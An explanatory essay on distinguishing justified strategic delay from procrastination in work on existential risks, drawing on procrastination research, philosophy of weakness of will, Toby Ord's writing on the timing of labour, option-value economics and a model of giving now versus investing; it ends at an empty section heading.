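# When waiting is justified and when it is procrastination in existential risk work

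## What counts as waiting, and what counts as procrastination?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The most common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and powerful artificial intelligence (AI) whose values conflict with humanity's. People who want to reduce such risks usually have some freedom over when to act. Nobody knows whether or when the catastrophe they hope to prevent will happen, so a donor, a researcher or a minister can nearly always ask whether the same money, effort or law would do more good five years from now.

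Strategic delay is putting off an intended act because one expects the delay to do more good than harm. Procrastination is putting off an intended and important act even though one can expect the delay to do more harm than good. In practice, the two can look the same to an observer for years, since a charitable account sits untouched either way. More awkwardly, they can also feel the same to the person delaying.

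It matters what a person is holding back, because some things are easier to save for later than others. A donor who sets aside $100,000 for pandemic preparedness can invest it and give it, with whatever it has earned, in 2035. Doing this on purpose, in the expectation that the later gift will do more good, is called patient philanthropy. Working time can't be saved in this way. Someone who holds back her labour from a risk in 2027 can't use that year in 2040, so she is choosing what else to do with it. A government can hold back a rule, such as a duty on firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and a company can hold back a precaution, such as a limit on what its AI systems may do without human approval. The text of a rule loses little through delay, but the people it would protect go without that protection in the meantime, and they are mostly not the people who chose to delay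 it.

### Direct work and capacity building

Someone who puts off direct work on a risk may still be preparing to address it. Direct work is work or spending aimed at a particular risk, such as developing a vaccine, testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour, or negotiating limits on warheads. Capacity building means creating money, skills, people, institutions or influence that someone can use on a risk later. A doctoral student in virology who plans to go into pandemic defence may do no direct work for five years while working sixty hours a week. Those years benefit pandemic defence if she finishes her doctorate, enters the field as planned, and does so in time to help.

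In a 2014 essay on this kind of timing, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work on existential risk will probably continue for decades and that the benefit of much of it depends heavily on when it is done, with some labour worth most early and some later. He wanted people to put more effort over the following decade into what he calls meta-level work, which means setting the course of the whole effort, improving one's own abilities, and growth.

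Ord gave that advice for a set period, which is now over. Whether or not the advice still holds, the time limit was sensible, because skills, savings and networks reduce no existential risk until somebody uses them for direct work. A person can work hard at building capacity and still be putting off direct work, for instance by enrolling for a third master's degree or running yet another strategy retreat. How hard someone works during a delay doesn't prove whether the delay is a good one. Money in an investment fund, for example, grows while the donor does nothing.

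### How psychologists define procrastination

Most research on procrastination concerns students and their coursework, with a smaller amount on tax returns, job hunting and saving for retirement. Researchers didn't design their definitions of procrastination for foundations or ministries, but the definitions apply fairly well to both, and the cases where they don't fit are instructive.

*The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007), a review that pools 691 correlations from earlier studies, defines procrastination as choosing to put off something one meant to do, despite expecting to be "worse off" for it. Every account of procrastination involves delay. The person must also have intended to act, because at any moment there are thousands of things she could be doing, and it would be odd to say she is putting all of them off. Someone who has never thought of giving to pandemic preparedness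 is therefore not procrastinating about it. Finally, the delay must be irrational, which for Steel means that she chooses it while expecting it not to be the best course for her own interests, preferences or goals.

Two details of Steel's definition matter for existential risk. First, it requires an intention to act, which excludes people who meant to delay from the start. A philanthropist who has always planned to give in 2040 cannot be procrastinating on that gift until 2040 has passed, so a sufficiently distant plan protects him from the charge for a very long time. Second, the definition differs slightly from the dictionary entry that Steel cites in support of it. The dictionary describes deferring action "especially without good reason", whereas Steel requires the person to expect to lose by deferring. Many people who delay without good reason don't know that they lack one, so they may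 not expect to lose by it.

Steel also notes that some writers use "procrastination" as praise. Peter Bernstein wrote in 1998 that whoever acts gives up the option of waiting for new information, and that the more uncertain the outcome, the more valuable "procrastination" may be. The gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more is real, and is usually called option value. But it is a reason for strategic delay, and Steel sets this use of the word aside as secondary. He finds a trace of the same double sense in Thucydides, who saw procrastination as the most criticised of traits, useful only for delaying a war while making preparations that would shorten it. In present terms, that exception is a case for building capacity first.

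Wieber and Gollwitzer, in *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, reach nearly the same place by setting four conditions. A person procrastinates if she

- has committed herself to the goal,
- has the opportunity to act on it,
- expects to be worse off later if she delays, and
- voluntarily decides to put the act off.

Wieber and Gollwitzer give the example of a student who leaves a chapter unread. She meant to read it, had the book and the time, knew that skipping it would endanger her course credit, and chose to read it later. They point out that anyone watching her would miss most of this and see only the unread chapter.

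The conditions exclude a person who simply forgets to act, because she never decided to delay. They also exclude a person who fails to recognise a good opportunity, as many donors do. But Wieber and Gollwitzer do count some failures to stop. An investor procrastinates if he knows he should get out of a losing position but puts it off because selling would mean admitting the mistake. Continuing to wait can be the same kind of failure. A donor who chose years ago to save rather than give, now suspects that this was wrong, and keeps putting off looking into it is also procrastinating.

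### Klingsieck's seven parts

*When Good Things Don't Come to Those Who Wait* (Klingsieck, 2013) gives the fullest comparison of procrastination and strategic delay. Researchers had been using one word for different kinds of delay, some harmful and some useful. Klingsieck broke their most-cited definitions into seven components, then checked whether each applied to procrastination and to strategic delay.

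| Component | Procrastination | Strategic delay |
|---|---|---|
| The person delays an act, whether a visible deed or an inner one such as a decision | Yes | Yes |
| She intends to start or finish it | Yes | Yes |
| The act is necessary or matters to her | Yes | Yes |
| She delays by choice, and outside circumstances do not force her to | Yes | Yes |
| The delay is unnecessary or irrational | Yes | No |
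| She delays despite knowing that it may do harm | Yes | She may know of possible harm, but is confident that the gains will outweigh it |
| Discomfort or other bad consequences come with the delay | Often | Possibly, but she expects a net gain in the long run |

Waiting and procrastination both involve voluntarily delaying an important act that the person intends to do. They differ in whether the delay makes sense, what the person expects from it, and how it turns out for her. Klingsieck therefore defines procrastination as the voluntary delay of an intended and important activity despite expecting the bad consequences to outweigh the good ones.

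Klingsieck concludes that delay can be useful but procrastination cannot. This contradicts research on "active procrastination", a term Chu and Choi introduced in 2005 for people who put work off on purpose, like the pressure, meet their deadlines and are content with the result. The evidence favours Klingsieck here. *Towards a Dimensional, Multifactorial, and Integrative Approach to Procrastination in Everyday Life* (Rebetez, Barsics and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Chowdhury and Pychyl measured active procrastination alongside other kinds of delay, it was unrelated to self-reported procrastinating behaviour but rose with purposeful delay. The people described as active procrastinators were therefore delaying strategically.

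Real delays are harder to classify than the table suggests. Rebetez and colleagues asked six adults to describe times they had put something off, and collected seventeen examples, including an unopened pile of mail, a phone call to an old friend, and a course of medication not yet begun. Only three of the seventeen met every criterion for procrastination. In six, outside obstacles such as interruptions or missing data explained at least part of the delay. In others, people could not say whether the task had mattered to them. One participant said that storing some toilet paper was not important, then said that it was. The interviewers had defined procrastination loosely, as putting something off until later, so a low count under stricter criteria is unsurprising. Still, the result suggests that knowing someone keeps putting a task off is not enough to conclude that they are procrastinating.

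### Is procrastination weakness of will?

Many people would describe procrastination as failing to do what you know you should do. Philosophers call this weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* defines it, in the traditional sense, as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what would be better overall.

Sarah Stroud denies that procrastination is weakness of will. The denial appears in an essay in *The Thief of Time*, a 2010 collection on procrastination edited by Chrisoula Andreou and Mark White, and Arpaly, in a review of *The Thief of Time*, sets out how it goes. Acting against one's better judgment happens at a moment. Procrastination happens over a stretch of time, and there may be no one moment at which it occurs. Consider a donor who has been meaning to fund work on nuclear risk. On no particular Tuesday does she judge that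 she must give that day, since Wednesday would do just as well; yet the years pass. (Tenenbaum, in *The Vice of Procrastination*, argues that a person can be irrational over a whole series of choices without making a single irrational one.)

The philosopher Richard Holton popularized a newer conception of weakness of will as failure to stick to a resolution. Stroud replies that people can only break a resolution they have made, and that procrastinators typically have no proper intention, or only a vague one that Stroud calls "anemic". Someone who always meant to see a doctor at some point but never did has not broken a resolution, because they never made one.

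Arpaly finds that this fits some cases very well but doubts that it fits all of them. People sometimes make a specific plan and still procrastinate. A donor may write "transfer the money" in her diary for 1 March and, when the day comes, move the entry to April. Her intention was far from anemic, so the example seems to refute the claim that procrastination always involves a missing or feeble intention. It is less effective against Stroud's narrower claim that procrastination and weakness of will are different things, because that claim requires only that some procrastinators never resolved on anything, and many never did.

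Ang (2012), in *Procrastination as Rational Weakness of Will*, criticises Stroud's case on different grounds. On Ang's reading, the case gets most of its force from the assumption that acting against one's best judgment is always irrational. Ang rejects that assumption and argues that at least some procrastinators act rationally when they go against their own judgment. A programme officer, for instance, might conclude that she ought to approve a grant, keep putting off signing it, and later realise that she had been bothered all along by a gap in the accounts, which her judgment hadn't taken into account. But people who merely dislike signing things feel reluctant too, so Ang's point, even if correct, is a poor excuse for one's own delays.

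The dispute matters in practice for work on existential risk. Steel counts a person as procrastinating only if she intended or had committed herself to the act, and so do Wieber and Gollwitzer. Many people have something weaker than an intention or commitment. They care about the risk, have some money or a useful degree, and mean to do something about it when the right chance comes along. It is hard to say whether such a person is delaying anything on the psychologists' definitions, but on Stroud's account she is close to a typical procrastinator.

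### The person who has talked himself into it

A larger problem is that Steel, Klingsieck, and Wieber and Gollwitzer all count a delay as procrastination only if the person expects it to leave him, or his goals, worse off. Someone who has persuaded himself that the delay is wise therefore does not procrastinate on any of their definitions, however long he delays and however weak his grounds are.

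Wieber and Gollwitzer discuss a version of this in people who stay with a failing course of action. Some stay because they feel compelled to complete an investment, and they may expect good results until the end. Wieber and Gollwitzer conclude that these people are not procrastinators. That is a reasonable way to define the word, but it also means that someone who delays for a bad reason is not procrastinating if they sincerely believe in the reason.

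Klingsieck's scheme classifies the same person inconsistently. His delay is unnecessary, like a procrastinator's, but he is confident that the gains will outweigh the harm, as a strategic delayer would be. Real people can also fall between the two categories. For *Academic procrastinators, strategic delayers and something betwixt and between*, Lindblom-Ylänne, Saariaho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 28 students at the University of Helsinki who had earned too few credits in their first year, and coded each interview against the seven components. They classified ten students as strategic delayers and ten as procrastinators, though only four of the procrastinators met all seven criteria. One student had had a family crisis. The remaining seven had delayed needlessly but gave no sign of having known that it might hurt them, so the researchers had to create a new category for them.

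The figures come from a small group of volunteers, and Lindblom-Ylänne and colleagues counted a student as aware of the harm only if she said so outright, so some of the seven may have known without saying so. The coding also relied on what students told the interviewers, so some of the ten strategic delayers could have been classed as strategic because they gave a plausible account of their jobs and sports, whether or not it was the real explanation. Klingsieck partly recognizes this problem in a footnote, which explains that "voluntary" means only that the person chose to delay, not that she understands her real motives. But none of the seven components tests for those motives.

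The gap is wider with existential risk than with coursework because the usual correctives are missing. A student who fools herself about an essay gets a bad mark. Steel cites an H&R Block survey that put the average cost of procrastinating on taxes at $400, mostly through errors made in a rush. A donor who waits faces no comparable deadline or penalty. He keeps his money while he waits, and any harm from the delay falls almost entirely on other people. "Worse off" therefore has to refer to his goal of reducing the risk, since he may be comfortable himself. Steel's definition allows for this, as he counts goals among the things a person can fail to serve. The donor may never feel the discomfort that often accompanies procrastination and that might have made him reconsider.

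One way to close the gap is to judge the delay by an outside standard instead of the person's own expectations. According to Arpaly's review, the philosopher Olav Gjelsvik does roughly this in the same collection, treating procrastination as acting later than one should, when the reasons for acting sooner hold whether or not the person sees them. This definition covers the man who has fooled himself, but it also covers someone who weighed the evidence carefully and got it wrong, and she has a different problem that needs a different remedy.

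### Four kinds of delay

It helps to ask separately whether the available evidence supports the delay and what keeps the delay going. The answers give four cases, illustrated below with invented examples.

A donor has set money aside for the early detection of pandemics and is choosing between two designs for a monitoring network. A trial that compares them will report in eight months. Neither team could use the money sooner, and the donor has no better use for it. She is waiting because the report will help her choose, and she will give when it comes out, so the wait is justified.

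*An honest mistake.* The director of a small foundation holds back its nuclear risk budget for three years because she believes the organisations in that field have all the money they can use. In fact, several are short of money and laying off staff, as a few phone calls would have revealed. Perhaps she was careless, but the belief really is her reason for waiting. When a colleague shows her the redundancy notices, she starts making grants that month.

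*Knowing procrastination.* An engineer at an AI company has agreed to write the plan for what staff should do if someone steals the company's most powerful model. He has the time and the authority to write it. He knows that every month without a plan leaves the company exposed, but he answers email instead. His delay meets Steel's definition of procrastination and all four of Wieber and Gollwitzer's conditions.

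*Rationalised delay.* A programmer has promised himself to leave his job for AI safety research, but says he is waiting until it is clearer when transformative AI will arrive. A friend sends him Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which argues that the evidence cannot settle that date and that people can plan under the uncertainty rather than wait for it to resolve. The programmer agrees with all of it, then mentions that his share options vest in two years and that the housing market is difficult. The uncertainty about dates was never what kept him in his job, and he would stay even if it were resolved.

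Rationalised delay is delay that would continue even if the reason given for it no longer held, because that reason is not what sustains it. The person giving the reason may sincerely believe it.

The four cases overlap when a person has a good reason to wait but something else keeps them waiting. Suppose a second donor is waiting for the same trial of pandemic monitoring. The trial is worth waiting for, but he also hates parting with money and would find another reason to keep it if the trial ended tomorrow. For the next eight months he does exactly what the first donor does, and the evidence supports him. His delay is still rationalised, but this will show only in the ninth month, when the trial is over and he finds a new reason not to give. Mixed motives like these are probably normal, because few people who have a sound reason to keep their money or a pleasant job are sorry to have it.

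The scheme is harder to apply to governments and companies, because the people in them can have different motives. When a ministry shelves a rule on DNA synthesis "pending further evidence", one official may sincerely want the evidence, another may know that the delay is dangerous, and a third may be glad to avoid a quarrel with industry. The question about motives still has an answer, but it depends on whether the ministry's process would revive the rule if the evidence arrived.

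Onlookers are not very reliable judges of whether a delay is procrastination. In *Looking into the role of internal norms of delay*, Klingsieck and van Eerde asked 132 students to classify the delays in six short scenarios as procrastination, strategic delay or inevitable delay. In their first results, whether students mistook other delays for procrastination seemed to depend partly on social norms, how strongly they disapproved of wasted time, and how neurotic they were. If that holds beyond students, a conscientious and anxious person may well accuse herself of procrastinating when she is waiting for good reasons. Easygoing people probably make the opposite error, though the study, as described, did not show that.

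### Justified at the time, or right in the end

Whether a wait was justified depends on the evidence at the time of the decision. Whether it turned out well depends on that and on luck. Some invented numbers make the difference plain. A donor can fund a project today that does 10 units of good, or wait a year for the results of a trial. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the trial will lead her to a project worth 20 units, a 20 per cent chance that it will teach her nothing, so that she funds the 10-unit project after all, and a 10 per cent chance that a pandemic comes first and the money does no good. The expected value of waiting is

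0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 16 units,

against 10 for acting now. If her estimates are reasonable, she should wait. One time in ten she will end up with nothing, in the middle of a pandemic, and people will ask why she sat on the money. She will still have been right to wait.

Suppose a donor faces worse odds, with a 20 per cent chance of the 20-unit project, a 30 per cent chance of the 10-unit one, and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. Waiting has an expected value of 7 units, so he ought to give today. He waits anyway because he dreads the paperwork, and he happens to get the 20-unit project. His delay did more good than giving today would have done, but it was still procrastination if he knew the odds. If he had miscalculated the expected value, it would have been an honest mistake.

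"The evidence at the time" should include evidence that the person could easily have obtained. Otherwise people could justify waiting by staying uninformed, and the foundation director who never picked up the phone would count as justified. How much a person should investigate depends on the stakes and on the effort required. It is reasonable to expect a few phone calls before someone holds back three years of grants.

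In most of life, results eventually correct bad judgment. A manager who always waits too long loses customers and may notice the pattern. People working on existential risk get almost no such feedback. Suppose that delaying a safety measure for a year raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected harm is enormous, but 999 times out of 1,000 the delay will make no visible difference. Someone who delayed for a bad reason can then easily take the uneventful year as proof that there was no hurry.

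## How can waiting do more good than acting now?

A donor who expects to do 16 units of good by waiting for a trial, rather than 10 by giving today, gains from what she will learn by next year. Her money may also grow while she waits, and somebody may build a tool that makes the same work cheaper. These gains depend on different facts, though they are easy to confuse when defending a delay. A wait that is justified by what she would learn may not be justified by how much her money would grow.

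### What a wait has to deliver

Waiting to learn more helps only if the knowledge will arrive in time and could change what the person does. The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose a foundation holds back its pandemic budget until virologists agree on which family of viruses is the most dangerous. If the foundation would fund the same wastewater monitoring whatever they decided, their answer can't improve the grant.

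A donor who waits so that she can give more later usually invests the money. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation doubles in about fourteen years. But if she wants to pay for research, and researchers' pay rises by 3 per cent a year above inflation, the hours of research she can afford double only after about thirty-six years. The research must also still be worth paying for when she spends the money.

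Skills, like money, can grow during a wait. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill (2019) notes that many people find it odd for a donor who wants to do the most good to invest her money and give it later, yet think it obvious that an 18-year-old with the same aim should go to a good university, which takes four years. He suspects a bias towards whatever is customary. He may be right, but the donor's wait is somewhat harder to justify. Most 18-year-olds can't yet do much direct work on a risk, so they give up little by studying, whereas a charity can use the donor's money straight away.

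A better tool is worth waiting for if it will arrive without the help of the people waiting. A group that puts off checking AI systems for hidden flaws until someone automates the checking may be the group that would have automated it. The tool also has to help defence more than it adds to the danger. Cheaper machines for making DNA, for instance, would speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens. The obvious candidate today is AI that can do safety research.

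### Ord on the timing of labour

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord recommends a decade of meta-level work. He starts with the example of a woman who considers AI the largest risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most serious risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of it. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Ord doesn't blame her for lacking foresight, but he thinks she relied on luck when she could have worked later with a better idea of what was needed.

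The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. If this were the only consideration, an hour of work on existential risk would be worth more the later it was done.

Ord then gives reasons for working early. One is *course setting*. If a movement is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists, every year before it changes course adds to the waste, so finding the better course is worth most at the start. Another is *self-improvement*, since someone who takes a degree at 20 has far longer to use it than someone who takes it at 55. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep, which for an organisation include becoming less likely to collapse.

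*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord's modest example is money in a bank or the stock market, which might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. His ambitious example is movement building, where an early hour could well produce a hundred later ones. A movement can grow by more than 10 per cent a year while some sympathetic people are still easy to reach, and then it levels off. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

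The last reason is *serial depth*. Some research may have to be done in sequence, with each step relying on the results of the one before. If preventing a catastrophe takes ten such steps of two years each, the work needs twenty years' notice, and adding a thousand researchers in year nineteen won't make up for a late start. Ord is less sure of this reason than of any other on his list, because the examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

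Serial depth is also the only item on the list that favours early *direct* work. Course setting, self-improvement and growth favour early preparation, so Ord suggests building money, influence and a body of supporters first, then doing the specific research when the threat is closer. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for general resources because their owners can turn them to whatever proves most important.

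Ord thinks the effects are large. He finds it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014, when he was writing, had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't say what the second figure is measured against. If he means ten times what that labour would achieve as later research, then an hour of movement building in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. That is a very large ratio to base on plausibility, and he offers no data for either estimate. His "tenth" also combines several gains: learning which risk matters, leaving to others what they would have done anyway, and using tools that people build later. Someone who expects no better tools and is fairly sure that nobody else will do the work should discount early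 research much less.

Ord makes exceptions for some early research. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible, or which parts to focus on. It can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. And a movement that does only abstract work for years will struggle to keep its members and donors. He justifies all of this research because it helps with course setting, self-improvement and growth.

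These exceptions may cover a good deal of direct work. In reply to a copy of the Global Priorities Project essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), one commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. The commenter also recommended working like programmers who build something small, see how it works and only then decide what to do next, because hands-on work teaches things that theorising can't.

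Another commenter argued that people who start early in a growing field do a larger share of the total work. Someone replied that this was an illusion, because whoever does the easiest work first leaves harder work for everyone else, so the effects cancel out. The reply is right if most researchers join the field before the danger arrives. But if AI became dangerous in ten years and most safety research came after twenty, those later researchers would be too late to do the easy work, and the person who replied conceded that this would be a reason to hurry.

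### The advice twelve years later

Ord's advice depended on when he expected the risk from AI to arrive. He cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

That step was too quick, because an even chance by 2040 means an even chance that it happens before then, and the essay made no separate plan for that case. But the survey's dates still aren't obviously wrong. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years, though some forecasters expect it much sooner.

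Even so, on the survey's dates, between a third and a half of the time left in 2014 has gone. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Someone who fully accepted the essay in 2014 should therefore be doing more direct work in 2026. Anyone who still quotes it as a reason to put off direct work is ignoring the dates its conclusion depended on.

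Ord now thinks that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. His 2014 essay did not include this factor. He still defends slow projects if the payoff is large enough, and thinks that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more.

In 2026 a curator on the EA Forum reshared the essay and asked whether the community had divided its resources correctly over the decade, or should have built up more funding, power, general expertise and numbers. A poll asked whether it should have invested more in growth at the expense of research. One reader, who agreed only slightly, was reluctant to second-guess what seemed a marked success, but thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had several times drawn people and money away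 from projects that were growing well. Another said their answer came mostly from a sense that people who expect powerful AI soon have too much influence over the discussion.

A few opinions like these can't settle the matter. The poll also presented growth and research as alternatives, but some of the best work has been both, such as Allan Dafoe's early work on AI governance. When Ord first met Dafoe, around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to consult them. But this example was chosen with hindsight, and a fair test of the 2014 advice would also need to include the movement-building projects that failed.

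### Keeping a choice open

Ord's preference for flexible resources closely resembles an idea from economics. Forty years before his essay, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied choices that nobody can undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who doesn't know what the forest will be worth to later generations might average the estimates and compare the result with the benefits of the road. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no special dislike of risk.

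They go wrong because they ignore the chance to look again. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning for a choice over two periods. Write P for the later benefit of preserving the forest and D for the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. A planner who commits now can do no better than pick the higher average, max(E[P], E[D]), where E stands for the expected value. A planner who keeps the forest and learns the true values before choosing can expect E[max(P, D)]. The gain from keeping the choice open is the difference:

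option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The value of learning before choosing can't be negative, because choosing with knowledge of what each option is worth is at least as good as choosing without it. The value is zero if the planner learns nothing, or if the same option is best whatever she learns.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned the same idea into a rule for business investment, the subject of their 1994 book. An example from Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how it works. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year for ever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, at even odds, and stay there. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, $100 a year starting now is worth $1,100, so building at once brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and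 builds only if the price goes up, its expected profit in today's money is

0.5 × (1,500 − 727) = $386,

where $1,500 is the value today of $150 a year from next year on, and $727 is the value today of paying $800 next year.

The firm should wait, even though building now is profitable. In general, a firm should start an irreversible project only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the value of the option the firm gives up by going ahead. Here that total is $800 + $386 = $1,186, but the factory is worth only $1,100.

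The option to wait is worth having only when acting is hard to reverse *and* the wait brings news. Suppose the firm could sell the factory back for the full $800 after a year. It would then build at once, collect a year's sales and return the factory if the price fell, for an expected profit of about $414. Now suppose the firm cannot sell the factory back, but will learn nothing about the price before deciding next year. Waiting would only postpone the $300 profit, reducing its value today to about $273. Even when both conditions hold, waiting can be the worse choice. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the year of lost sales would outweigh the benefit of seeing the price first.

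Donors can almost never recover money spent on existential risk, so the first condition usually holds for them, but it holds less strongly if they give in stages. A one-year grant to a new laboratory commits a donor to far less than an endowment does, so she has less reason to wait before making it.

Learning is the condition that more often fails. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) distinguishes uncertainty that clears up by itself from uncertainty that clears up only for someone who starts the work. In one example, a project pays $2.80 when complete. Its first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that it will then need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the firm can spend the first dollar and abandon the project if it needs the second phase, which gives an expected profit of 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40. It would learn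 nothing by waiting. In a contrasting example, a project costs $3 today and will cost $2 or $4 next year whatever the firm does, so the firm does better to wait.

Much of the uncertainty Ord calls nearsightedness could clear up with time alone, or only if someone does the work to resolve it. Everyone will eventually know which party controls a legislature in 2029. But we may learn whether a particular method for overseeing AI systems works only after somebody has spent two years trying it, which is the commenter's argument for hands-on work. A donor who waits for this second kind of knowledge is relying on others to do that work, and she should check whether they are.

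Option value can also count against waiting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. The cost of adopting a policy is sunk, which favours waiting for better information, but the damage done in the meantime may be permanent, which favours acting at once. Pindyck cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which, when both are present, greater uncertainty can shift the best policy in either direction. Human extinction is the extreme case of permanent damage. Waiting protects the forest in the economists' example, whereas a donor who delays a grant on nuclear risk keeps her money but leaves the warheads in place.

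Donors can also easily count what they would learn by waiting and forget what they would lose. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that are both called option value. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measures the value of learning for someone who has already postponed acting. Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of postponing, which is the figure a donor needs. Even a donor who is certain to learn a great deal by next year may do better to give today.

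Few people have measured how large these gains are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. It found that option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued a year to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up. Neither result carries over to existential risk, but the difference between them is a reason to estimate option value case by case instead of assuming it is large.

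### A fund with two projects

An invented example puts the gain from learning and the danger of waiting side by side. A fund has enough money to back one of two projects. Only one of them works, and today the odds are even. The project that works does 1 unit of good, the other does none, and the fund can't get its money back. Acting now is therefore worth 0.5. (Splitting the money doesn't help if half the money does half the good.)

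If the fund waits a year, it will choose the right project with probability q. But there is a chance h that it never gets to choose. This is the hazard rate: the chance per year that waiting is cut short because the danger arrives, or because the resources or the will to use them are lost. Waiting is worth q(1 − h), so the fund should wait only if

q(1 − h) > 0.5, which is the same as h < 1 − 0.5/q.

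| What a year's wait brings | Chance of then choosing rightly (q) | Wait only if the hazard rate (h) is below |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive trial | 1 | 50% |
| A good but fallible pilot study | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| A few hints | 0.55 | about 9% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | never |

The fund can accept almost any plausible hazard while it waits for a decisive trial, but much less if it expects only a few hints. People are prone to confuse the two situations. When they say "things will be clearer next year", they seem to expect decisive evidence (q = 1), but often the evidence will be only a weak hint (q = 0.55). If the hints take five years to arrive instead of one, the fund faces the hazard in each of those years, and the highest annual hazard it can accept drops from about 9 per cent to about 2 per cent.

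Projects usually take time to work, so a fund that acts now may be too late as well. If the hazard rate is constant, this lag doesn't change the limits in the table. For a project that needs three more years to take effect, acting now is worth 0.5(1 − h)³ and waiting a year first is worth q(1 − h)⁴, so the factor for the three years cancels when the two are compared. Ord makes a similar calculation for writing another book, which he expects to take about five years to have any real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. That discount applies even if he starts tomorrow, so only the further years added by a delay count against putting the book off.

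The example leaves out growth and better tools, and either can change the answer. Suppose the fund earns 5 per cent a year, and 5 per cent more money does 5 per cent more good. Waiting is then worth 1.05 × q(1 − h), and even a fund that will learn nothing should wait if the hazard rate is below about 4.8 per cent. But that fund would be waiting for its money to grow, and it should say so. If it tells its supporters that it is waiting to see which project works, they will watch for news that isn't coming instead of checking the return on its investments and the price of research, which could show that the wait is a mistake.

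## What does waiting cost if the danger may come first?

Whether investment growth can justify waiting depends on the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance that the danger arrives. A fund earning 5 per cent a year breaks even at a hazard rate of 4.8 per cent. Most published estimates for human extinction from all causes are far below that rate, but several current forecasts for the arrival of dangerously powerful AI are far above it. The same reasoning can therefore lead one donor to save for a century and another to give this month, depending on which hazard they consider.

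### Interest against extinction

In 2020 Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of donations, published a simple model in which a donor either spends all her money now or invests it for a century and then spends it. Until she spends it, humanity has the same small chance of dying out every year. Her spending permanently lowers that chance. One unit of money halves it, halving it again takes two more units, and the next halving takes four.

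With costs rising so steeply, a larger sum later might seem hardly better than a small sum now. But consider how long humanity can expect to last. At a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the answer is about 500 years. One unit of money cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, which makes it 1,000 years. A second unit cuts it to about 0.067 per cent, which makes it 1,500. Every unit adds the same 500 years, so twice the money does twice the good, provided that anyone is still alive when she spends it. If r is the yearly interest rate and p the yearly chance of extinction, waiting another year pays when

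(1 + r)(1 − p) > 1, which is the same as r > p/(1 − p).

When p is small, p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so giving now is better than giving later if the yearly chance of extinction exceeds the interest rate. Dickens converted a collection of published risk estimates into yearly figures, which averaged 0.23 per cent, with a highest value of 0.71 per cent. Nearly any long-term investment earns more than that after inflation, so on this model a donor should nearly always wait.

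The model leaves out what everyone else will do. Suppose that donors have $1 billion between them, that halving the risk costs $10 million, and that the rest of the world will spend $1 trillion on reducing it a century from now. The interest rate needed to justify waiting then rises from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent, because the world's later spending will do a great deal of good if humanity survives until then, which makes surviving the first century more valuable. If halving the risk costs $100 billion instead, the required rate is only 1.2 per cent. Dickens also dropped the assumption that reductions in risk last for ever. If they last a century, and the donors have more than 2.7 times the money needed to halve the risk, giving now is better at any interest rate.

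For a donor concerned with AI, the bigger problem is the hazard rate itself. The 0.23 per cent covers only catastrophe, but money for making AI safe can lose its use without one, because a grant comes too late once powerful AI exists and has turned out either well or badly. Dickens accepted that donors should add the yearly chance of this to the chance of extinction, and that doing so favours giving sooner. The added chance may be many times larger than the 0.23 per cent.

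### Preparing for an early danger

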